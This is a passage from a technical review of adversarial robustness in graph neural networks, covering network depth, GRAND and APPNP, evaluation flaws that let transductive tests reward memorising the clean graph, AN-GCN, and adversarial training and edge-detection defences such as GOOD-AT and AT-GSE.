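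The bound is too loose to predict an actual gap, however. If $\eta KC$ is 2, then after 200 updates the first factor alone is about $10^{60}$, but a gap in accuracy can't exceed 100 percentage points. Cao and colleagues therefore also measured the gap and found that it generally widened as they added layers, though in that experiment they attacked the node features, not the edges. A network with a wider gap isn't necessarily worse. One that is 95% accurate on attacked training nodes and 70% on attacked test nodes has a gap of 25 points, but it is still more accurate than one that has no gap because it scores 40% on both.

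### Experiments with different depths

Experiments that vary a network's depth under attack are hard to find. In *Adversarially Robust Neural Architecture Search for Graph Neural Networks*, Xie, Chang and colleagues (2023) developed a program that searches for robust GNN designs and can choose the number of layers. Under heavy poisoning attacks, the networks it found outperformed existing robust ones by 12.1% to 23.4%. But the program chose depth together with several other parts of the design, so we can't tell whether depth contributed to the gain.

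*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) compares networks with one, two and four layers when the attacker changes training labels but not edges. The method could generally certify a smaller share of predictions for deeper networks. An exception was a GCN on a two-class version of Cora-ML, which was less robust with two layers than with one, but more robust with four against small attacks. Skip connections never reduced certified robustness and often increased it. Robustness was also higher on graphs with more links and more homophily, so averaging over more neighbours helped when most of them had the right label.

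Gosch and colleagues tested trained networks, including APPNP and a GCN, against edge attacks. APPNP uses the same formula as GPRGNN but with fixed coefficients, which give a node's own scores a weight of 10%. It averages ten times, and their GCN averages twice. After ordinary training on Citeseer, APPNP classified 72.2% of unattacked papers correctly, about the same as the GCN's 72.0%. Under an attack with a 25% global budget and local caps, APPNP's accuracy was 48.3% and the GCN's was 45.3%. The difference was much larger with the certificate for three added edges, where APPNP scored 32.9% and the GCN 1.7%.

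A network can therefore use more rounds of averaging without becoming less robust if it also keeps some of each node's own information. In the attacked two-triangle graph without noise, APPNP's coefficients would preserve 18% of the signal, while ten rounds of plain averaging would leave 0.1%. But APPNP differs from a GCN in other ways, such as computing all the scores before averaging, so comparing the two can't show how much of APPNP's advantage comes from its coefficients.

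GRAND, an earlier network, combined less oversmoothing with greater robustness. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Random Neural Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs*, designed it to address both problems. In each round of training, GRAND sets the features of randomly chosen nodes to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. It then takes the mean of the original features and the results of averaging once, twice and so on up to $K$ times:

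$$\bar X=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\hat A^{k}\tilde X,$$

where $\tilde X$ contains the features after the random deletions. An ordinary neural network classifies each node from its row of $\bar X$. GRAND repeats this with different random deletions, and an additional loss penalises differences between the resulting predictions. A node can't rely too heavily on any one neighbour, because that neighbour's features may be missing in the next round.

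When Feng and colleagues added 10% more edges to Cora at random, GRAND's accuracy fell by 7%, the GCN's by 12% and the graph attention network's by 37%. GRAND's advantage also grew with the strength of Metattack. In a separate experiment, adding layers reduced the accuracy of the GCN and the attention network from about 75% to 20% and made their representations of different classes indistinguishable, while GRAND became more accurate with more rounds of averaging.

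None of this proves that GRAND was more robust because it smoothed less. Its formula always gives a node's original features a share of $1/(K+1)$, which could explain both results. With six rounds of averaging, it would preserve 28% of the signal in the attacked two-triangle graph, compared with 1.6% for plain averaging. The random deletions could also have made it more robust without affecting oversmoothing. The extra loss is a less likely explanation, since Feng and colleagues found that even without it, GRAND was more robust than the other two networks. Neither attack was adapted to GRAND, so an attacker who knew how it combines the features might have done more damage.

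## How a model can seem robust by memorising the training graph

In 2019, Xu and colleagues reported that adversarial training made a GCN considerably more robust to edge perturbations without making it less accurate. Gosch and colleagues later found that most of this gain came from the test conditions, under which a network can do well by memorising the clean graph, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that adversarial training suits graphs.

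### The first reported success

With a budget of 5% of Cora's edges, adversarial training lowered the GCN's error under attack from 28.0% to 22.0%. Xu and colleagues call this figure the attack success rate, but it includes the roughly 18% of papers that the network misclassifies without any attack. The attack itself added 9.8 points to the error after ordinary training and 3.9 points after adversarial training. On Citeseer, it added 7.1 and 3.5 points. Adversarial training barely changed the error on the unaltered graphs.

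They also trained networks with larger budgets and tested each against attacks of several sizes. The table shows the error on Cora under attack.

| Training | 5% attack | 10% attack | 15% attack | 20% attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.9% | 32.7% | 36.7% | 40.2% |
| Adversarial, 5% budget | 22.0% | 32.1% | 36.2% | 40.1% |
| Adversarial, 10% budget | 23.9% | 26.4% | 33.4% | 36.3% |
| Adversarial, 15% budget | 24.8% | 27.7% | 29.7% | 36.3% |
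| Adversarial, 20% budget | 26.5% | 31.0% | 32.9% | 33.5% |

Larger budgets were harder to learn. Attacking each network at its own training budget raised the error by 3.8 points for the network trained at 5% and by 12.2 points for the one trained at 20%.

The gains were also largely limited to attacks of the size used in training. Training at 5% helped a great deal against a 5% attack but hardly at all against a 10% attack. Training at 20% lowered the error under a 5% attack by only 1.4 points. Against every attack, the best network was the one trained with the same budget. This may be because the training and test attacks both start from the same graph, so two attacks of the same size may change many of the same edges.

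### A perfect defence that needs only a copy of the graph

Xu and colleagues worked in the transductive setting, so the only thing that changes between training and testing is what the attacker changes. Gosch and colleagues point out that this makes a trivial defence possible. Take any trained GNN $f$ and store the clean graph $G$ alongside it. Whenever someone asks for a prediction on an altered graph $\tilde G$, discard $\tilde G$ and run the network on the stored copy:

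$$\tilde f(\tilde G)=f(G).$$

If an attacker links a paper on neural networks to ten papers on genetic algorithms, $\tilde f$ still classifies it from its original citations.

Let $\mathcal L(f)$ be the number of test nodes that $f$ misclassifies on the clean graph, and $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(f)$ the number it misclassifies on the worst graph in the perturbation set. The first of two propositions in the paper is that

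$$\mathcal L(f)=\mathcal L(\tilde f)=\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f).$$

Any GNN has a perfectly robust version with the same accuracy as the original. This follows from the definition of $\tilde f$, whose predictions never change.

The other proposition is that this defence solves the min-max problem of adversarial training. It assumes that the network has the lowest clean error that its design allows, and that the attacker may also leave the graph unchanged. The proof has three steps:

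1. Since the attacker can leave the graph alone, no network's worst-case error is lower than its clean error.
2. The lowest worst-case error that any of these networks can reach is therefore at least as high as the lowest clean error.
3. The network with the lowest clean error, combined with the stored graph, has a worst-case error equal to that clean error. None of the networks can do better.

The proof does not depend on the size of the perturbation set, so the defence would lose no accuracy even if the attacker had an unlimited budget. In this setting, neither the missing bound on edge changes nor the GCN's averaging over neighbours is an obstacle. A GCN on its own can be immune to every edge change only if it gives all nodes the same class, but this defence avoids that limit by storing the graph outside the GCN.

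The defence is useless in practice, because it also ignores every genuine change to the graph. A stored list of the network's predictions for Cora's 2,708 papers would work equally well. Gosch and colleagues argue that robustness to evasion attacks matters mainly where the data can also change naturally, and a model must withstand malicious changes while still generalising to new data.

In the inductive setting, a stored copy of the training graph is no longer enough, because the error is an average over the graphs that could arise when new nodes join, and a network can't have memorised edges that did not exist during training. Gosch and colleagues say earlier researchers noticed similar problems in tests of attacks that add nodes and in work on certificates.

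### How pseudo-labels reveal the clean graph

None of the earlier papers on adversarial training for GNNs gave a network a stored copy of the graph, and none reported perfect robustness. But many used self-training, which lets information about the clean test nodes into the training. It has two stages. A first network $f_{\theta'}$ learns in the ordinary way from the $m$ labelled nodes and then predicts a class for each of the others. A second network, with new random weights, trains on all $n$ nodes, using these predictions as pseudo-labels where the true label is missing. Combined with adversarial training, the objective becomes

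$$\min_\theta\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\,y_i\right)+\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\,f_{\theta'}(G)_i\right)\right].$$

In the second sum, the network takes the altered graph $\tilde G$ as input, but its targets come from the clean graph $G$. In the transductive setting, the nodes in this sum include the test nodes. Training therefore teaches the network to reproduce the label that another network predicted for each test paper before the attack. On Cora, with 140 labelled papers, these pseudo-labels make up about 95% of the training targets.

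Gosch and colleagues say that the method Xu and colleagues published in 2019 includes self-training. The 2019 paper doesn't list self-training as a step in its training algorithm, but its loss is a sum over all nodes, most of which have no label.

To separate the two effects, Gosch and colleagues trained GCNs on Cora in four ways: normally, with adversarial training only, with self-training only, and with both. Adversarial training used PGD with a 10% budget. Self-training alone produced most of the gain in accuracy under attack. Adding adversarial training raised that accuracy only slightly, and adversarial training alone could even make the network less robust. They found the same pattern with other networks, with a 5% training budget and on Citeseer.

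Self-training does not fully explain the 2019 results, however. If pseudo-labels made a GCN more robust in general, the network trained at 5% should also have withstood a 10% attack better than the ordinary one, but its error was only slightly lower, at 32.1% compared with 32.7%. So some of the gain at 5% seems to depend on the training and test attacks matching.

### A trained network that memorises the answers

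GPRGNN can make full use of the leaked answers because it learns how much weight to give a node's own features, whereas a GCN always mixes them with the features of the node's neighbours. Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN using self-training and a budget of 100%, which allows roughly as many changes as the graph has edges. The table gives its accuracy on the clean graph and under four attacks with the same budget. FGSM is a greedy attack that flips one edge at a time.

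| Graph | Clean | PGD | PR-BCD | GR-BCD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.0% | 81.7% | 81.4% | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Cora-ML | 81.8% | 81.7% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 80.9% |
| Citeseer | 71.8% | 71.8% | 71.4% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

Accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points, even after an attack large enough to rewire most of the graph. A GCN trained the same way on Cora lost accuracy rapidly as the attack grew.

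Gosch and colleagues conclude that GPRGNN had come to behave like a network without a graph and had memorised which pseudo-label goes with which set of features. Its high accuracy supports this explanation. Kipf and Welling's network without a graph also learned from 140 labels on Cora, but it classified only 55.1% of the test papers correctly, 27 points fewer than GPRGNN. If GPRGNN barely uses the edges, its extra accuracy most likely comes from the pseudo-labels, which contain what the first network learned from the clean citations.

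Some of this may be real learning, because a network trained on a couple of thousand pseudo-labels also learns which words go with which topic. That knowledge would help it classify new papers, while memorised answers would not. A transductive test can't separate the two effects, because the training graph already contained every test paper.

The result also limits what we can conclude when a model fails in this setting. If a GCN does badly where a trivial solution exists, its fixed averaging may be the cause, but the test still doesn't measure how well the GCN would handle new nodes.

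### How AN-GCN classifies nodes without edges

AN-GCN, the network that Liu and colleagues proposed instead of adversarial training, classifies nodes without reading the edges. Its design starts from an older form of graph convolution that uses the graph's Laplacian matrix, $D-A$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. On a graph with $N$ nodes, this matrix has $N$ eigenvectors, each with one value per node. A node's values in all the eigenvectors describe its position in the graph. In the two-triangle graph, for example, one eigenvector is positive on one triangle and negative on the other, so its sign at a node shows which triangle the node is in.

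If $U$ is the matrix with the eigenvectors as columns, its row $u(v)$ is the position of node $v$. The network's output for that node is

$$y_v=\sigma\left(u(v)\,\Theta\,U^{\top}X\,W\right),$$

where $X$ contains the features of all nodes, and training adjusts the diagonal matrix $\Theta$ and the weights $W$. The edges affect the output only through $U$. AN-GCN therefore replaces $U$ with positions from a second network, the generator.

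The generator receives random noise, but the noise tells it which node to place. Node number $n$ gets noise from a normal distribution centred on

$$(2n-N-1)\,r,$$

where $r$ is half the width of the range assigned to each node. On Cora, the first paper's noise is centred on $-2{,}707r$, the second's on $-2{,}705r$, and so on up to $2{,}707r$. The ranges lie side by side and hardly overlap, so in effect the generator translates a node's number into a position.

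The classifier, which Liu and colleagues call the discriminator, trains against the generator in a loop:

1. The program picks a node, draws noise from its range, and has the generator turn the noise into a position.
2. It moves the corresponding column of $U^\top$ a small step towards the generated position. This matrix initially holds the real graph's eigenvectors, and it gradually fills with generated values.
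3. The discriminator learns to give the correct label when it sees the node's real position and a random wrong label when it sees the generated one.
4. The discriminator's weights stay fixed while the generator learns to produce positions from which the discriminator gives the correct label.

AN-GCN's training is a game between two networks, which fits Liu and colleagues' definition of adversarial training, but the opponent produces node positions rather than edge changes. Once trained, AN-GCN needs only the nodes' numbers and features to make predictions.

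### Accuracy on clean and poisoned graphs

On Cora, AN-GCN had an accuracy of 0.8227, and a one-layer GCN with the same kind of convolution reached 0.7934 at best, a difference of 2.93 percentage points. The published paper gives the difference as 0.0293%, a hundredth of the correct figure, while the preprint has 0.0293 without the percent sign. The abstract gives AN-GCN's accuracy as 82.7%, perhaps a misprint for 82.27%.

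A one-layer GCN is a weak baseline, since GCNs usually do better on Cora with two layers. In a separate comparison in the preprint, Liu and colleagues report 82.6% accuracy for AN-GCN and 80.0% for a GCN on the clean graph. AN-GCN was slightly less accurate than the graph attention network (GAT) and RGCN, the robust variant that represents nodes by Gaussian distributions.

It is also unclear what the accuracy measures. The generator's loss rewards correct labels and compares generated positions with real ones only indirectly, through the discriminator. If a node's label is used in training, the generator can learn a position that produces that label. The accuracy therefore measures how well AN-GCN predicts unknown labels only if the test papers' labels were kept out of training, but Liu and colleagues do not report how they split Cora's papers into training and test sets.

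The AN-GCN preprint assumes that the user can train the model on a clean graph and treats poisoning as a secondary concern, but it includes a test in which Metattack changed the training graph. The table shows accuracy on Cora.

| Edges changed | GCN | GAT | RGCN | AN-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 84.1% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| 5% | 76.6% | 80.2% | 76.9% | 80.9% |
| 10% | 70.5% | 75.0% | 72.4% | 79.3% |
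| 25% | 47.6% | 55.1% | 50.5% | 77.9% |

AN-GCN lost less than five points where the GCN lost more than 32. On Citeseer, with 25% of the edges changed, AN-GCN scored 69.9% and the GCN scored 56.7%. These differences are large, but Metattack is older than AN-GCN, and Liu and colleagues do not describe adapting the attack to their network. An adaptive attacker would look for edges that mislead the generator during training.

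### What AN-GCN's immunity is worth

AN-GCN is similar to the defence that swaps the clean graph back in. Both get their edge information during training and ignore any later version of the edges. AN-GCN stores this information in its weights, while the other defence stores the graph itself. This comparison is an inference from the two designs, as Liu and colleagues do not describe their network as memorising the graph.

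Both are therefore immune to every evasion attack that only changes edges, whatever the budget. A stored list of predictions would be immune too, so this immunity is not evidence that AN-GCN has learned to tell false edges from real ones. AN-GCN's advantage over such a list is that it still uses the features and can respond when they change, but this also means that an attacker who can edit the features can influence its predictions.

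Genuine edge changes have no effect either, so AN-GCN would miss the takeover of a social media account if only the account's links changed. To use new links, the operator has to retrain the network on the current graph. Edges that an attacker has already inserted can then influence what the network learns, which turns an evasion attack into a poisoning attack. The more often the graph changes, the harder it is to justify assuming that the training graph is clean.

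New nodes are a more basic problem. AN-GCN has a noise range for each of the $N$ nodes in the training graph, and the generator has never learned where to place node $N+1$. Adding a node would also shift every existing range by half its width, according to the formula for the centres. An operator could keep the old ranges and give the new node the next free one, but the generator's output there would be arbitrary. The matrices also have a fixed size, because each position consists of $N$ numbers.

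Liu and colleagues leave graphs that change over time to future work, but one of their examples is a financial network in which a model predicts users' credit. To assess a new applicant, a lender using AN-GCN would first have to retrain it on a graph that includes whatever contacts the applicant had chosen to add.

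## How adversarial training performs on nodes it has not seen

AN-GCN cannot classify new nodes without retraining, and a stored copy of the training graph doesn't help with them. Gosch and colleagues therefore tested adversarial training on nodes that joined the graph after training. Adversarial training made some networks much more robust, usually with little or no loss of accuracy on the clean graph.

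### The test on new nodes

On most graphs, Gosch and colleagues trained on 20 labelled nodes per class, validated on another 20 per class, and tested on 10% of all nodes. The remaining nodes stayed in the training graph without labels. On Citeseer, which has 2,110 papers on six topics, this gives 120 labelled training papers, 120 validation papers, 211 test papers and about 1,660 unlabelled ones. The training graph did not include the validation and test papers or any of their links.

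The networks trained on the clean graph for ten updates, then against attacks with a budget of 20%. To decide when to stop, the program also attacked the validation papers and kept the weights that gave the lowest loss on the attacked graph. Training also used pseudo-labels, but only for the unlabelled papers in the training graph, so the networks could not learn anything from them about the test papers' clean links.

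After training, the attacker targeted all the test papers at once. On Citeseer, a 25% budget allows about 90 edge changes. The attacks were adaptive, meaning that they used the gradients of the network under attack to choose edges. How an attack chooses edges can greatly affect accuracy. In one set of experiments on Citeseer, the random attack DICE lowered a GCN's accuracy from 73.4% to 68.8% with a 25% budget. LR-BCD, the attack with local caps, lowered it from 72.0% to 41.7%.

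The table shows accuracy on the clean graph and under LR-BCD with a 25% budget. WikiCS is a network of Wikipedia pages about computer science. The artificial graph comes from the contextual stochastic block model, with the linking probabilities reversed so that most links connect different classes.

| Graph | GCN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
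| Citeseer | 72.0% / 45.3% | 74.2% / 50.8% | 73.7% / 70.1% |
| Cora | 79.9% / 47.9% | 81.8% / 61.7% | 82.4% / 70.0% |
| Cora-ML | 82.5% / 48.5% | 83.5% / 57.0% | 83.3% / 74.4% |
| Pubmed | 77.4% / 52.8% | 78.8% / 54.0% | 80.5% / 74.7% |
| WikiCS | 74.6% / 35.4% | 72.8% / 49.7% | 73.3% / 62.8% |
| Squirrel | 42.0% / 15.8% | 40.0% / 28.4% | 37.8% / 33.8% |
| Artificial graph | 62.0% / 45.1% | 86.5% / 59.6% | 85.5% / 67.0% |

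On Citeseer, the attack lowered the ordinary GCN's accuracy by 26.7 points and the adversarially trained GPRGNN's by only 3.6. GPRGNN was also protected against attacks of other sizes, with an accuracy of 70.6% under a 5% budget, 70.4% under 10% and 70.1% under 25%. In the 2019 experiments by Xu and colleagues, by contrast, adversarial training gave a GCN little extra protection against attacks that differed in size from those in training.

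Clean accuracy fell noticeably only on Squirrel, where it was 2.2 points lower than with ordinary training. This drop could be due to chance, since the standard errors are 0.6 and 1.4 points, but training without local caps also lowered accuracy there, by 2.0 points.

A model can have high accuracy under attack and still do worse than a classifier that ignores the edges. On the artificial graph, the class means are 1.5 standard deviations apart, so the best classifier that ignores the edges would be right about 77% of the time. The adversarially trained GPRGNN fell below that, to 72.1%, with an attack budget of only 10%.

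All these figures are averages over three random splits, and they vary considerably between experiments. In another set of runs on Citeseer with the same attack and budget, the adversarially trained GPRGNN was 64.6% accurate instead of 70.1%. The ordinary GCN was also less accurate, at 41.7% instead of 45.3%, so GPRGNN's lead was almost the same, at 23 points compared with 25.

### What the network and the training each contribute

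The adversarially trained GPRGNN differs from the ordinary GCN in its architecture, its use of pseudo-labels and the attacks used in its training. Gosch and colleagues also trained networks with pseudo-labels but without attacks, so these effects can be separated. The table shows accuracy under LR-BCD with a 25% budget.

| Graph | Network | Ordinary training | With pseudo-labels | With pseudo-labels and attacks |
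|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | GCN | 45.3% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| Citeseer | GPRGNN | 50.8% | 63.7% | 70.1% |
| Cora | GCN | 47.9% | 57.3% | 58.3% |
| Cora | GPRGNN | 61.7% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| Cora-ML | GCN | 48.5% | 55.8% | 59.4% |
| Cora-ML | GPRGNN | 57.0% | 65.5% | 74.4% |
| Pubmed | GCN | 52.8% | 57.9% | 60.7% |
| Pubmed | GPRGNN | 54.0% | 61.8% | 74.7% |

Pseudo-labels account for a large part of the improvement, even though they can't leak the test papers' links. On Citeseer, they increased the number of training targets from 120 to almost 1,800 and raised GPRGNN's accuracy under attack by 12.9 points. Adding attacks during training then raised it by half as much. GPRGNN's clean accuracy stayed about the same with pseudo-labels, so the extra targets helped mainly when some edges were wrong.

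Adding attacks to the training raised the GCN's accuracy by only 1.0 to 3.6 points on the four graphs, but raised GPRGNN's by 2.4 to 12.9. GPRGNN's lead over the GCN ranged from 1 to 14 points after ordinary training, and from 12 to 15 points after training with pseudo-labels and attacks. So the GCN's poor results do not show that adversarial training fails on graphs in general.

APPNP is a cleaner comparison because it differs from GPRGNN mainly in having fixed averaging coefficients. After the full training, its accuracy under the same attack was 56.4% on Citeseer, 62.6% on Cora, 61.4% on Cora-ML and 64.0% on Pubmed. Learning the coefficients therefore raised accuracy by between 7 and 14 points.

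But a network that can learn how to use a node's neighbours does not always learn to use them robustly. ChebNetII also learns a filter, using a different family of polynomials. On Citeseer, adversarial training with local caps brought its accuracy under attack to 61.7%, better than the GCN. On Cora it reached 57.9%, about the same as the GCN, and its clean accuracy varied widely between splits.

The graph attention network (GAT) improved more than any of these networks on Citeseer, from 29.4% to 53.7%, but remained slightly behind the adversarially trained GCN. It did much better than the GCN against attacks without local caps, though this result is hard to trust because the search for such attacks often fails on GATs.

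### Comparison with Soft Median

Soft Median GDC was one of the strongest existing defences against evasion when Gosch and colleagues ran their experiments. It replaces each node's links with weighted links to up to 64 nodes in the wider neighbourhood, then takes an approximate median.

Under LR-BCD with a 25% budget, Soft Median was 61.5% accurate on Citeseer, 62.7% on Cora and 65.5% on Cora-ML. The adversarially trained GPRGNN was 7 to 9 points more accurate on each dataset. It was also more accurate on the clean graphs, by 0.8 points on Citeseer, 5.4 on Cora and 1.6 on Cora-ML.

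The comparison is not quite even, however, because Soft Median trained without pseudo-labels. Even without attacks in training, GPRGNN with pseudo-labels matched Soft Median on Cora-ML and beat it by 2 points on Citeseer and 5 on Cora. We can't tell how much of GPRGNN's lead would remain if Soft Median also trained with pseudo-labels.

GRAND, which randomly deletes node features during training, came closer. In the separate Citeseer runs, its accuracy under the same attack was 59.7%, with a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with 64.6% for the adversarially trained GPRGNN.

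### Whether training and test attacks should match

Gosch and colleagues conclude that the perturbation set should suit the application, because a network is most robust to the kind of attack it trained on. Their results only partly support this. The table shows GPRGNN's accuracy under attacks with a 25% global budget, with and without local caps.

| Graph | Trained with caps: capped attack | Trained with caps: uncapped attack | Trained without caps: capped attack | Trained without caps: uncapped attack |
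|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 70.1% | 60.9% | 68.5% | 64.3% |
| Cora | 70.0% | 60.9% | 72.1% | 66.3% |
| Cora-ML | 74.4% | 60.8% | 76.7% | 69.0% |
| Pubmed | 74.7% | 59.9% | 76.3% | 68.8% |

Against uncapped attacks, training without caps was better on all four graphs, by 3 to 9 points. Against capped attacks, training with caps was better only on Citeseer. On the other three graphs, training without caps led by about two points, which is within the standard errors.

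The perturbation set without local caps includes every graph that satisfies them, so training on it can prepare a network for attacks with or without the caps. Training without caps also made GPRGNN rely less on each node's neighbours, which protects it from any kind of edge change.

The case for local caps therefore has to rest on keeping the network responsive to genuine links, not on accuracy under attack. These tests measure that responsiveness only through clean accuracy, which was 2.5 points higher with caps on Cora and higher by about one point or less on the other graphs. The tests also count a prediction as correct if it stays the same after an attack has rewired most of a paper's neighbourhood, so they may reward training without caps for over-robustness.

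### A larger graph

The experiments on arXiv, a graph of about 170,000 papers, are closer to practical use because the test papers are newer than the training papers. All the training papers have labels, so training uses no pseudo-labels and any improvement comes from the attacks in training. Gosch and colleagues trained with a 5% budget and capped the changes at each node at a quarter of its links. The table shows accuracy under LR-BCD.

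| Network | Training | Clean | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | ordinary | 70.6% | 61.6% | 52.4% | 48.4% |
| APPNP | adversarial | 68.2% | 63.1% | 56.5% | 54.0% |
| GPRGNN | ordinary | 71.9% | 63.9% | 54.6% | 52.3% |
| GPRGNN | adversarial | 70.9% | 64.4% | 55.9% | 53.5% |

Changing 1% of the edges lowered the ordinary GPRGNN's accuracy by eight points. Adversarial training recovered very little of this loss and lowered clean accuracy by one point. Against attacks without local caps, the adversarially trained GPRGNN did worse than the ordinary one, with 48.4% accuracy compared to 50.3% at a 10% budget. APPNP gained more from adversarial training than GPRGNN did and was slightly more accurate under the strongest capped attack, the reverse of what happened on the small graphs.

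Gosch and colleagues attribute this to the different structure of the arXiv graph. The short search during training may also contribute, since it covers only a tiny part of the possible node pairs. Each update takes around ten seconds, so the maximum of 3,000 updates would take more than eight hours, and a much longer search would slow training considerably.

### Removing attack edges instead of resisting them

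Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, doubt that adversarial training should carry over from images to graphs at all. They argue that the network learns wrong answers when an attack changes a node's correct label but training still uses the old one. Their argument assumes that the attacker can change a node's surroundings drastically, and they acknowledge that limiting the changes at individual nodes might solve this.

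They chose a different one. An attacked pixel blends into the picture, but an attacked edge remains a separate object that a program can delete if it recognises it. Their method, GOOD-AT, uses attacks to train a detector of suspicious edges:

1. Train an ordinary two-layer GCN on the clean graph and then leave its weights unchanged.
2. Attack the clean graph with PGD, which involves random draws and so produces different edges each time.
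3. Train a small neural network to distinguish the attacker's edges from the original ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to obtain between 5 and 20 detectors.
5. Before making predictions, delete every edge that at least one detector flags.

Each detector judges an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ from the list

$$e_{uv}=\left[f(\tilde A,X)_u,\ f(\tilde A,X)_v,\ x_u,\ x_v\right],$$

where $f(\tilde A,X)$ contains the GCN's representations on the attacked graph and $x_u$ and $x_v$ are the original features. The features are there because an attack can make the representations unreliable.

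This is adversarial training only in a loose sense, since the GCN itself is never trained on an attacked graph. But it gives a reason to limit attacks by how noticeable they are, because the defender removes the edges that the detectors flag. A false alarm from any one detector is enough to delete a genuine edge. If each of 20 detectors wrongly flagged 1% of genuine edges, independently of the others, together they would delete 18%. In practice, using more detectors did not reduce clean accuracy on Cora, which was 84.5% with five and 85.3% with 20.

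Most of the experiments are transductive, but Li and colleagues also ran an inductive test. They trained on 10% of the nodes, validated on 80% and tested on the other 10%, which they removed from the graph while training the GCN and the detectors. The table shows accuracy under a PGD attack with a 10% budget. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between papers that have few words in common.

| Graph | GCN | Soft Median | Jaccard-GCN | GOOD-AT |
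|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 59.3% | 67.2% | 70.3% | 76.0% |
| Citeseer | 49.8% | 62.3% | 59.8% | 69.2% |

The attack was apparently not adaptive, since Li and colleagues used a GCN as a stand-in for the attacked model and applied the detectors only after PGD had chosen its edges. Jaccard-GCN's good result on Cora also suggests that the test was easy, because an attacker who knew its rule could evade it by linking papers with similar words.

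GOOD-AT was tested against adaptive attacks on Cora in the transductive setting. One attack discards every edge that the detectors would flag and draws others instead. Another adds the detectors' scores to the attacker's objective as a penalty. With a 15% budget, GOOD-AT's accuracy was 81.6% under ordinary PGD, 76.5% under the attack that discards flagged edges and 78.6% under the one with the penalty. An undefended GCN's accuracy was 66.4% under ordinary PGD.

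Li and colleagues hypothesize that attackers face a trade-off, because edges that look ordinary enough to pass the detectors also do less damage. Jo and colleagues, by contrast, found that an adaptive attacker could pass simple statistical tests while losing almost none of its effectiveness. A learned detector is plausibly harder to evade because it evaluates each edge separately. But the attacks Li and colleagues used may not be the strongest possible. The attack with the penalty could take the detectors into account throughout its search, yet it did less damage than simply discarding flagged edges, so it probably missed better options.

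It is also uncertain exactly how much accuracy GOOD-AT loses when an attack evades its detectors. In another experiment with ordinary PGD on Cora, its accuracy with a 15% budget was at most 76.8%, nearly five points below the 81.6% it had here. That difference is almost as large as the drop caused by the stronger adaptive attack.

### Training on graphs with more energy

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, keep the min-max form of adversarial training but change how they produce the altered graphs. They start from the singular values of the adjacency matrix, $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_n$, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The graph subspace energy is the sum of these values over a chosen range:

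$$\text{GSE}(A,\beta_1,\beta_2)=\sum_{i=\lceil\beta_1 n\rceil}^{\lfloor\beta_2 n\rfloor}\sigma_i(A).$$

The numbers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, between 0 and 1, set the range. On Cora and Citeseer, stronger attacks led to higher energy. Liu, Liang and colleagues therefore look for altered graphs that have both a high loss and a high energy:

$$\min_\theta\max_{\tilde A\in\mathcal B(A)}\left[\mathcal L(\theta,\tilde A)+\gamma\,\text{GSE}(\tilde A,\beta_1,\beta_2)\right],$$

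where $\mathcal L$ is the network's loss and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the energy. In each round, their method, AT-GSE, changes the matrix in the direction that raises the loss. It then adds a constant to the singular values in the chosen range, keeps the larger ones as they are and discards the smaller ones.

High energy may partly reflect a larger number of edges. The squared singular values add up to twice the number of edges, so an attack that mainly inserts edges has to raise some singular values, whether or not it does any damage. Changing singular values directly also makes most entries of the adjacency matrix fractional. The printed algorithm has no step that restores whole edges or enforces the edge budget, so the network may train on matrices outside the perturbation set in the formula.

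The experiments are inductive and follow the set-up of Gosch and colleagues. AT-GSE changes only the network's weights, so a gradient attack on the trained network is already adaptive. The table shows accuracy on Citeseer without pseudo-labels, both on the clean graph and under the LR-BCD attack with a 25% budget.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training with LR-BCD | AT-GSE |
|---|---|---|---|
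| APPNP | 70.9% / 56.0% | 72.0% / 57.8% | 74.0% / 65.2% |
| GPRGNN | 59.6% / 45.1% | 59.4% / 53.8% | 72.9% / 67.9% |

AT-GSE's 14-point lead over LR-BCD training on GPRGNN is weak evidence that it is the better method, because the networks it beat were unusually inaccurate. The ordinary GPRGNN classified only 59.6% of clean papers correctly. Gosch and colleagues also trained an ordinary GPRGNN without pseudo-labels, and theirs classified 74.2% correctly. Their adversarially trained GPRGNN, which did use pseudo-labels, reached 70.1% accuracy under attack, higher than AT-GSE's.

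The results for APPNP are more convincing, since its clean accuracy after ordinary training was close to the 72.2% that Gosch and colleagues found. AT-GSE raised its accuracy under attack by 9.2 points, compared with 1.7 for LR-BCD training. But the ordinarily trained APPNP also withstood the attack better here than in the earlier experiments, where its accuracy fell to 48.3%, so either the data split was easier or the attack was weaker.

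Liu, Liang and colleagues report averages over ten runs, but some clean accuracies have a standard deviation of zero. They may have trained one network and repeated only the attack. If so, the runs don't show how much the results would vary with different training papers.

### What the tests leave out

These experiments include almost no large graphs. Li and colleagues used only Cora and Citeseer because most attacks and defences cannot handle much larger graphs, and the largest graph used to test AT-GSE has 19,717 nodes. The only graph tested with more than 100,000 nodes is arXiv, where adversarial training helped least. By comparison, the transaction network that Dai and colleagues attacked in 2018 had more than two million nodes.

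The attacker cannot add nodes in any of these tests, even though the inductive setting concerns graphs that keep gaining new nodes. Li and colleagues compare their inductive test to node injection because the test nodes arrive after training, but their attacker still changes only edges. Gosch and colleagues think their training procedure could extend to injected nodes as long as they can calculate gradients, but they have not tried it.

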